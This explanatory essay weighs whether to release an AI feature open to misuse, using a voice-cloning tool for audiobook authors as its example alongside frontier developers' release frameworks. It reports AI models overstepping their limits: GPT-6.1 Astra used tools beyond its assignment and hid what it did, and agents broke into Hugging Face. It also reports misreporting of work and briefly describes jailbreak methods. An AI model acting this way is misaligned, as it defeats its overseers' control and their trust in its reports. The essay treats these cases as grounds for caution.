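# Deciding whether and how to release a finished AI feature that could be misused

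## The decision a team faces when a risk appears late

An AI feature is a product function that depends on a machine-learning model, such as a tool that drafts emails, edits photographs or reads text aloud. Before the public can use it, someone has to decide whether to release it, release it with limits, delay it, change it or drop it. Most of these launch decisions depend on quality and timing. The decision is harder when the feature works well but the team learns that people could use it to hurt others.

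Suppose a company sells software to authors who record their own audiobooks. Its team has spent a year on a feature that learns a voice from a short recording and then reads any text in that voice. The authors who tried it liked it, the engineers have fixed the bugs they know of, and launch is two weeks away. Then a tester takes a clip of a colleague from a public video, uploads it without asking, and produces a convincing phone message in which the colleague begs a parent for money. The feature worked as designed, and neither the colleague nor the parent is a customer.

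Criminals already use cloned voices this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to an impostor posing as a loved one. In one study it cites, listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

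### What misuse is

Misuse is a person's use of a feature to cause harm, whether or not the terms of use forbid it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on severe risks from advanced AI, sorts harms partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The user has it in misuse, and the AI system has it in misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against what its developer wanted. Nobody has it in a mistake, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Bengio and colleagues use the broader word "malfunction", which covers both unreliable systems and systems that escape human control.

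The same output can be a malfunction in one case and misuse in another. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech functions found instances where the model unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. Engineers can treat that as a bug, but they have no bug to find when a user requests an imitation to deceive somebody's mother.

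Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce a risk when there is no adversary. But a person who wants to do harm will change tactics when the first attempt fails, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety. Every improvement that makes the cloned voice more natural for the author also makes it more useful to the fraudster. Such a feature is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, often through the same request.

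How much weight the team should give the risk depends on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of the two. The tester at the audiobook company has shown that the harm is possible, but the team also needs to know how many people would try the same thing, which it can't estimate from one demonstration.

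### Why the warning comes late

Teams sometimes discover a risk late because of negligence, but much of the delay comes from the way they build AI products.

Testers look for misuse by red-teaming, which means trying to misuse the feature themselves before real abusers do, and they need a working version to do it. Ahmad and colleagues describe what testers can learn at each stage. A raw early model is hard to use, generally understates what the finished one will be able to do, and gives a false picture of how safe the product will be. A later version with its safeguards in place gives a more accurate picture, though it may still lack the enforcement and response systems that surround a live product. The evidence about misuse therefore improves as the launch date approaches, but it is complete only once the product is deployed and users already have it.

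Combining functions can also create unexpected risks. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, an article for product leaders from the industry alliance Tech Coalition, Potapov gives the example of a text-writing product that gains voice cloning. The product could already write a plausible plea for money, and now it can also speak that plea in a relative's voice. Neither function allowed this kind of impersonation alone, so a team that reviewed them separately could have approved both. The same problem can affect safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in its report on protective measures that tests of a whole system can expose weaknesses in components that work correctly in isolation. Abusers can also combine products from different companies. Potapov describes an abuser who writes a script with one firm's tool, clones a voice with another's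 and fabricates evidence with an image generator, so that no firm sees the whole sequence.

Product teams also build on models they did not make. An application can inherit misuse risks from the model underneath it, according to NIST, and the capabilities that matter for misuse are difficult to predict. If the supplier replaces the model with a stronger one a month before launch, the interface stays the same, but people may be able to do more with it. The earlier red-teaming tested the old model, so it no longer describes the product being released. Some safeguards also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, generally need retraining for each new model version.

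When a team schedules red-teaming last, every earlier delay cuts into the time left for it. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Testers of the earlier GPT-4 had up to six months, and a source cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said that dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into testing. The same article repeats a claim that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. These are anonymous accounts of a single company, and they concern whole models rather than features. Still, if the GPT-4 account is right, a few days of testing would have ended long before those capabilities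 were discovered.

### What the team can do

Sometimes a team can quickly fix a risk it finds late. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator found they could get past its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the block before deploying the system. The decision is harder when no quick repair removes the problem, and the team then has roughly seven options.

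| Choice | What it means for the voice feature | Main cost | Can the team reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Every customer gets it on the planned date | Victims bear whatever misuse follows | Partly: the team can switch the feature off but cannot recall the fakes |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users gets it, with a check before each increase | Slower growth; a small early group may contain no abusers, so the checks find nothing | Largely, while the group is small |
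| Access tiers | Verified narrators can clone a voice; everyone else picks from stock voices | Staff time for checks; honest users who cannot prove who they are lose out | Yes, though tightening later takes something away from people who rely on it |
| Narrowed function | The feature reads only in stock voices | The most valued use disappears along with the dangerous one | Yes, the team can widen it later |
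| Delay | Launch waits for better safeguards or better evidence | Lost income, ground lost to competitors, benefits that arrive late | Yes, except for the time |
| Drop | The team abandons the feature | All of its benefits | In principle; in practice the engineers move on and the code ages |
| Withdraw after launch | The team removes it from people who already use it | Interrupted work and lost trust, on top of the harm so far | The team can relaunch; it cannot undo the harm |

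The entry for release assumes that the feature runs on the company's own servers. If the company instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them. NIST advises developers to consider that this severely limits later attempts to roll the model back or prevent others from modifying it.

Developers with a great deal at stake have often released a product with added restrictions rather than releasing it unchanged or withholding it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether that was the right decision depends on how good the safeguards were.

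### Who is hurt and who benefits

If the audiobook company delays, the losses in the table fall on the company and its customers, but if it releases the feature and fraudsters use it, most of the losses fall on people who have no connection with the company. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure because the cost of developing a product leaves out part of the harm it does to society, and they expect firms to invest too little in preventing such harm as a result. Their example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them.

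People harmed by a product they don't use seldom appear in its statistics, since they have no subscription to cancel. Potapov points out that an abuser can write coercive messages with a text tool and send them through another service, so that no message triggers a filter and the victim never uses the product. Bengio and colleagues add that victims of AI-enabled fraud often hesitate to report it out of embarrassment. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a feature is harmless.

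Firms have some self-interested reasons to care about misuse. Potapov lists removal from app stores, lost business clients and action by regulators. The article is also meant to recruit members for the alliance and gives no figures for these losses, so it shows little more than that they are possible. But a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival.

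People who would benefit from a release are also absent from the decision. Software defenders need answers to some of the same questions that attackers ask, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive blocking can hamper them. An author too ill to spend weeks in a recording booth would gain a great deal from the voice feature. If the company shelves it, that author will probably never know and will not complain.

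### The safeguards

Almost every option short of dropping the feature relies on safeguards, measures that make misuse harder, rarer, less harmful or easier to catch. One safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline. Abusers respond with jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that make its safeguards fail, such as rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks suspected misuse. It can wrongly flag a harmless case (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative), and a stricter setting usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

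Other safeguards apply to the user. Identity checks tie an account to a real person or organisation. They let a company reserve risky functions for people it has vetted and make it harder for an abuser to open many accounts, but they also reduce honest users' privacy. Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time, which hinders a fraud aimed at thousands of people but does little against someone who needs a single fake. Monitoring looks for signs of misuse across many requests, typically with automated tools first and human reviewers for the doubtful cases. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers judge ambiguous material better than software does, but they are slow. Account bans shut out users the company has caught, but only until they can open a new account.

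Companies usually combine these measures, which engineers call defence in depth. If a classifier and monitoring each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. More will get through if the same requests tend to fool both, and a request worded to look innocent to a classifier may well look innocent to a human reviewer too.

### Where the positions part

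People who accept all of this still give the team different advice. Some would release the feature and fix problems as they appear, because real use reveals problems that tests cannot. Others would hold it until its safeguards pass a test the team set in advance. A third group would vary access by user, and a fourth would limit what the feature can do or drop it.

Part of the disagreement is about how bad the harm could get. For many risks, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate", which means deploying in stages, watching for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and tightening safeguards where harm appears. They reject this strategy for severe harms, which they define as those consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, because even the first one would be too damaging. They don't count harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, as severe. Voice fraud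 also happens regularly, so it would fall under "observe and mitigate". Their threshold suits catastrophes, but it is little help to a product team facing harms that are permanent for the victim and don't threaten humanity.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about facts. If a team cannot foresee how people will misuse its feature, a test before launch may measure the wrong thing, and the case for delaying release weakens. Access tiers are worthwhile only if filters and identity checks hold up against people trying to get around them. Releasing the feature and correcting it later depends on catching misuse before it does much harm. A team that has just spent a year on a feature may also let that effort, which it cannot recover whatever it decides, bias its judgment on all of these questions.

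## The case for releasing the feature and correcting it in use

The best-known defence of early release comes from OpenAI, which calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases AI systems in steps of increasing capability, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for this: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get to benefit from the technology. Opponents of restriction often add that one company achieves little by withholding what others already offer. OpenAI is writing about whole models, but a team with a single finished feature can make the same arguments.

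### What release is supposed to achieve

OpenAI holds that nobody can foresee every danger from theory or laboratory work. The difference in hours of use supports this view. Ten testers who spend two weeks on the voice feature use it for about 800 hours in total, whereas 200,000 customers who each try it for ten minutes use it for more than 33,000. Some customers will also have motives that no tester shares.

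OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Users saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss. It is weaker evidence that a small release would reveal fraud, because the failures were the model's own misbehaviour and employees have little reason to defraud anyone with their employer's product.

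Delay also keeps the feature from everyone who would have used it well. Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *Our principles* that as models get better at finding software flaws, defenders need to use them quickly to protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the openly available model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated because attackers move faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

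Restrictions can also obstruct people whose work is unrelated to security. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and therefore need a model without safety filters. It adds that a company that keeps control of its model decides alone what counts as acceptable use.

One argument for release is that people adapt better to a series of small changes than to one large one. Altman writes that society and technology "co-evolve", which takes time. A bank that has encountered a few cloned voices can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and a family can agree on a password, before the fakes become cheap and common. But people learn these precautions from harm to the first victims, who didn't agree to bear it.

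It also matters whether each release is a small step. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap, and concluded that developers should practice by treating weaker systems with outsized caution. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A product team can similarly ask how far its feature goes beyond what the public can already use. A slightly more natural synthetic voice is a small step, but the first tool that could clone a stranger's voice from ten seconds of audio would not have been.

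Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects to where this reasoning puts the burden of proof. He argued that OpenAI's statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). By that standard the audiobook company would have to launch, since one tester's fake phone message is not incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In a later essay, Altman leans towards caution under uncertainty, with limits loosened as evidence comes in. A team can accept everything OpenAI says about learning from use and still follow this more cautious rule.

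### How a staged rollout works

A team can learn from use without giving the feature to everybody on the first day. In a staged rollout, the team starts with its own staff, who will find bugs, confusing screens and functions that nobody planned, and can practise handling a complaint. The team won't learn much about fraud from them, so red-teamers need to act as abusers at this stage.

The team then opens the feature to a small share of customers. If it wants to learn about misuse, it should pick them at random, because a group of loyal authors will contain a smaller share of abusers than the customer base does. Even a random group may include no abusers. Suppose that 40 of the company's 200,000 customers would use the feature for fraud. If 1% of customers get it, each fraudster has a 99% chance of being left out, and the chance that all 40 are left out is 0.99 to the power of 40, or 67%.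 The last column of the table assumes that the team notices half of the fraudsters who get the feature.

| Share of customers | Customers | Expected fraudsters | Chance that the group contains none | Chance that the team notices none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 82% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2 | 13% | 36% |
| 25% | 50,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A clean result at 1% is therefore almost no evidence about fraud, while one at 25% is strong evidence that some assumption was too pessimistic. The real numbers will be less clear-cut. Fraudsters who hear that the tool works will open new accounts, so the rate of misuse will probably rise after the early stages.

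Before the first customer gets access, the team writes down what would make it stop the release. It might freeze the rollout after three confirmed impersonations in a week, and turn cloning off for everyone as soon as an impersonation costs a victim money. If the team waits to decide until a case comes in, authors will already depend on the feature, and someone will argue that the case should be an exception.

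OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stop rule of this kind for the company's research systems. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is useful for a product team because doubt leads to a pause without anyone having to prove harm first.

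A stop rule needs a switch, which should work on the company's servers, without waiting for customers to update an app, and should disable voices that customers have already cloned as well as new ones. If stock voices stay available, authors can keep working on their books, and the person on duty will hesitate less before using the switch. As an example of what is technically possible, a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI needs at most 35 seconds after the order to stop a model's output in research workloads. Most of the delay at the audiobook company would come earlier, while people decide whether to give the order.

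The team needs more than an absence of complaints to justify the next increase. The stage has to last long enough for complaints to arrive. If victims typically need three weeks to work out what happened, a one-week stage will produce few complaints even if fraud is common. The team should also plant some fake frauds and count how many its monitoring catches. Any repair made during the stage should survive a new round of red-teaming. If 2,000 customers produce 30 suspicious clips a day for human review, 50,000 customers will produce about 750, so the company needs to have enough reviewers in place before it adds the customers.

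OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in stages in September 2026. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed the release while it strengthened its protections. It planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then extend them to more defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". A few days is long enough to find out that a filter blocks too much honest work, but too short to notice misuse that surfaces slowly.

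### Marginal risk

The claim that withholding the feature achieves little depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Suppose fraudsters use the voice feature for 300 successful scams in its first year, with an average loss of $2,000. If 260 of those scams would have happened anyway with another company's voice cloner, the release added 40 scams and caused $80,000 of the $600,000 in losses.

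If the feature is easier to use than its rivals and only 150 of the scams would have happened without it, the marginal harm rises to 150 scams and $300,000, but the company would still see the same 300 scams in its records. It can count at least some of the scams, but it can only estimate how many would have happened anyway. A team that wants to launch can easily convince itself that this number is high.

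Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework in 2024 to make such estimates explicit. They designed it for models with published weights, but its six steps also suit a feature:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the new model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
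4. Look for evidence that the new model adds to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then used these steps to check seven studies of misuse, each on a different danger, such as voice-cloning scams. They found six of the analyses incomplete. They stress that those studies may still be right about the danger, but don't show on their own that open models made it worse.

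The framework gave opposite results in its two worked examples. For automated searches for software flaws, the marginal risk of open models came out low, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open ones. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, the marginal risk came out considerable, although Photoshop had existed for decades. People could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and others with no particular skill could then use the result. The existence of older tools is therefore a poor argument for release if the new tool is much easier to use.

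The conclusion about software flaws is also out of date. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Estimates of marginal risk need dates, because a team relying on one from two years ago may misjudge the current risk.

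Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision. It can't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by not releasing, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. So if the main reason to launch is that users will reveal dangers nobody thought of, the team can't also claim to have measured the marginal risk of those dangers beforehand.

### Whether others will offer it anyway

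GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the classic test of this argument. OpenAI worried about malicious uses, so it at first published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model, which has 1.5 billion. Two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy in August, a model of the same size trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

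Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" and credits the experience with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. That's a fair reading of how GPT-2 turned out, but the original caution failed for two separate reasons. The model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, and it was cheap to copy. Neither has to be true of the next system. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 family of models at around $6 million in early 2024 prices, far more than two researchers with cloud credits could afford.

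However, companies do spend that kind of money and then publish the weights, so it matters how long they take. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capability. In October 2026, it estimated a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

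On these figures, a developer that withholds a truly new capability can expect to delay its wider availability by several months. AISI, the British institute, describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. The audiobook company has less to gain from waiting, because criminals already clone voices with existing tools. If its feature is no better or easier to use than those tools, withholding it for six months protects almost nobody. If it is noticeably better, the argument that rivals will offer the capability anyway applies only to the part they can match.

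The leading developers have had to decide what they would do if a competitor released a dangerous system without protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve company policies on severe risks and finds that nine include conditions for halting a deployment. But a developer that halts while its rivals carry on may prevent very little harm. A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune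 (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but didn't mention this clause.

The conditions are stricter than the usual argument because they require proof that the rival product exists, not a guess that it soon will. A product team could usefully copy them. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it looks. If a competitor stops 20% of misuse, a company that used to stop 90% could fall to 25% and still keep the promise. Only the judgement about overall risk could prevent this, and it depends on how much risk the company would add, which will look small once the rival's product is out.

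A more serious problem is that every developer can reason this way. Suppose five companies sell equivalent voice cloners, and fraudsters will commit 1,000 scams a year as long as at least one of the five is on sale. Each company correctly calculates that withdrawing its own product would prevent no scams, because the fraudsters would switch to the other four. All five therefore keep selling, and the 1,000 scams happen every year. If all five had held back their products, none of those scams would have happened.

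Assessing marginal risk doesn't get the companies out of this situation. They would need a law, an industry agreement, or a public promise by each to hold back if the others do. The first company to release also can't use the marginal-risk argument, because its release adds all of the harm. If it launches because it expects rivals to launch next month, it may cause them to do so.

### What has to be true for this to work

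Release and correction is a sound plan when the first harm is small, the team can see it, and someone can undo it.

A staged rollout helps keep the harm small by limiting the number of users, but one fraudster with a cloned voice can still call thousands of people, so the audiobook company would also need to cap how much audio each account can produce. Detecting the harm is harder than limiting it, because the fraudster's calls take place outside the product. The plan depends heavily on how fast monitoring works in practice, and on giving people who aren't customers a way to report a fake.

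Whether anyone can undo the harm depends on the misuse. A bank may refund the parent, but nobody can retrieve a sexual image from everyone who has saved it, so a team whose feature can produce such images can't count on correcting its mistakes. Neither can a team that has published its model's weights.

OpenAI sets limits on its own argument. It accepts that some future models may pose unacceptable risks even relative to their benefits, and says it may then restrict access to trusted users, or release tools that an AI developed while withholding the AI itself. The voice feature is far less dangerous than that. For the fraud that the tester demonstrated, a small release with capped accounts and a working switch is reasonable to try, provided the company has some way of hearing from the parent.

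## The case for holding the feature until its safeguards pass a set test

Fixing a feature after release is too late to prevent irreversible harm, and problems that nobody reports may never be fixed. When a feature could cause either kind of harm, a team can decide before testing what would make it dangerous and how strong its safeguards would then need to be, and hold the feature until tests show that they are that strong. If the team sees the results before it sets the pass mark, it will be tempted to choose one that the safeguards already meet.

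In 2023, METR introduced this idea for the most capable AI models, and nine of the twelve company policies it later compared set explicit capability thresholds. These policies mostly address disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A voice cloner is unlikely to do that much harm, but the procedure also works for smaller harms, as long as the team can describe them precisely.

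### How the large developers do it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework with the same basic steps. METR compared the versions in force in December 2025. Companies revise these documents often, but OpenAI was still sorting dangers into the same two levels, High and Critical, in November 2026, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report for a new model.

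Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. For instance, attacking a power company might require finding an unknown flaw in its software and writing code to exploit it. Testers can check a model for each of those abilities separately.

The threshold is the level of ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly worsen a kind of severe harm that people can already cause, and Critical if it could make an unprecedented kind possible. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's corresponding level covers help to nearly the same kind of person, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI requires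 adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures the novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline closes a loophole in the marginal-risk argument. Suppose each year's model adds 10% to what a novice could do with the previous year's, and the threshold is a 25% gain. No model ever reaches the threshold if each is compared with the one before, but the third model passes it, with a gain of 33%, if all are compared with the starting year. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, and a company may end up restricting an ability that anybody can get from a model they download.

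The company then tests whether the model has the ability. The tests have to measure the most the model can do, because a model that refuses a question about toxins may still be able to answer it, and a jailbreak could get it to do so. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

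Results are often ambiguous, so the company also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In August 2026 OpenAI had expert assessments and a few days of results on Astra, which it was still preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. That doubt was enough for it to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Miles Brundage had complained that OpenAI favoured release until somebody proved the danger, but in this case the company required evidence of safety.

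Once a model is over the threshold, its safeguards need their own tests. For Astra, OpenAI combined refusals and classifiers with later detection of abusers who got past both. It reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Old attacks are worth rerunning because a new model can lose protection its predecessor had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, relays that this happened with GPT-6.2. Resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, and OpenAI recovered part of the loss by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

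Finally, someone has to judge the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The frameworks are vaguest on this point. OpenAI wants the risk "sufficiently minimized" and Anthropic wants it at "acceptable levels", and two honest people could disagree about whether the same results qualify. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder.

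### Launch criteria for one feature

The audiobook company has no biologists or automated attackers, but it can follow the same steps. It first writes an abuse case, a short account of who would misuse the feature, how, and who would be harmed. In this case, a stranger with no special skill takes half a minute of someone's speech from a public video, clones the voice, and phones one of that person's relatives to ask for money.

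The threshold could be that volunteers' relatives mistake a clone for the real person over the phone more than one time in ten. The tester's fake message suggests that the feature is well past this threshold. A small team can skip the experiment, assume that the feature is dangerous without protection, and spend its time on the safeguards.

Suppose the main safeguard is a consent check. Before the software clones a voice, the speaker must read aloud a random sentence from the screen, and the software compares that reading with the uploaded recording. The test for this check must define what counts as failure. For example, outside testers who know how the check works could make 59 different attempts to clone volunteers' voices from public recordings, and the company would not launch cloning if any attempt produced a working clone. A criterion such as "the consent check must be robust" is inadequate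 because it doesn't define failure.

The figure of 59 attempts is based on a success rate of one in twenty. At that rate, the chance that all 59 fail is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. If they do all fail, that is good evidence that the true success rate is below 5%. A team needs more attempts if it wants to allow for a success or two, or to show that the rate is lower still. The table uses 95% confidence throughout.

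| Successful clones allowed in the test | Attempts needed to show a success rate below 5% | Attempts needed to show a success rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to pick its row before it starts testing. If it makes 59 attempts, finds one success and continues to 93 as though that had been the plan, it has given itself two chances to pass.

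The calculation also assumes that the attempts are unrelated, and the team would learn little more from 59 rewordings of one trick than from a single attempt. Fraudsters can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of getting at least one clone. If the company locks an account after three failed checks, the chance per account falls to 14%. The criterion should therefore include the lock, and the testers should try to get around it by opening new accounts.

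A check that rejected everyone would pass this test, so the team also needs a criterion that protects honest customers. It might require that at least 190 of 200 authors who enrol their own voices get through on the first day. The 200 should include people with strong accents and people whose illness has changed their speech, because a sample without them could hide failures among the authors who need the feature most.

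If the safeguards fail the test, the engineers will repair them and ask for a retest. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. The audiobook company can guard against this with little extra work if its testers keep some of their attacks secret from the engineers and use those for the retest.

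### Finished models that companies held back

Anthropic made the first prominent decision of this kind in 2026. On April 7 it published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on AI governance, explains that Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for a responsible broad release. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders would have a head start before less careful actors had similar models. Estimates by Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute of how far open models lag suggest that such a head start lasts several months.

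On September 30, Google gave its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, only a limited release and said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always lead to such a long hold. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. The phased release began on September 3, less than four weeks after the company announced its doubts, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

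OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28 it confirmed that it had cancelled the release, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

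*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. Gangwar describes a model that used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

The first failure is striking because OpenAI had just reported progress on the same problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI responded by building a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the live product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's perfect score was evidently a poor guide to how the next model would behave. The test also came too late to prevent Sol's involvement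 in the break-in.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, not misuse, so the case is no evidence about fraudsters or hackers. It is relevant because OpenAI, much like the audiobook team, had a finished product, a launch weeks away and an unwelcome test result. Its decision shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure can cancel a launch over such a result.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison fits GPT-6.1 Astra well but fits the voice feature less well, because nothing in that feature is broken. It is more like a car that a robber could use for a getaway, which nobody expects a carmaker to hold back. The case for holding it has to rest on how often people would misuse it, how badly, and whether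 a consent check would stop them.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October, covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra.) OpenAI reported that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened internal security. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

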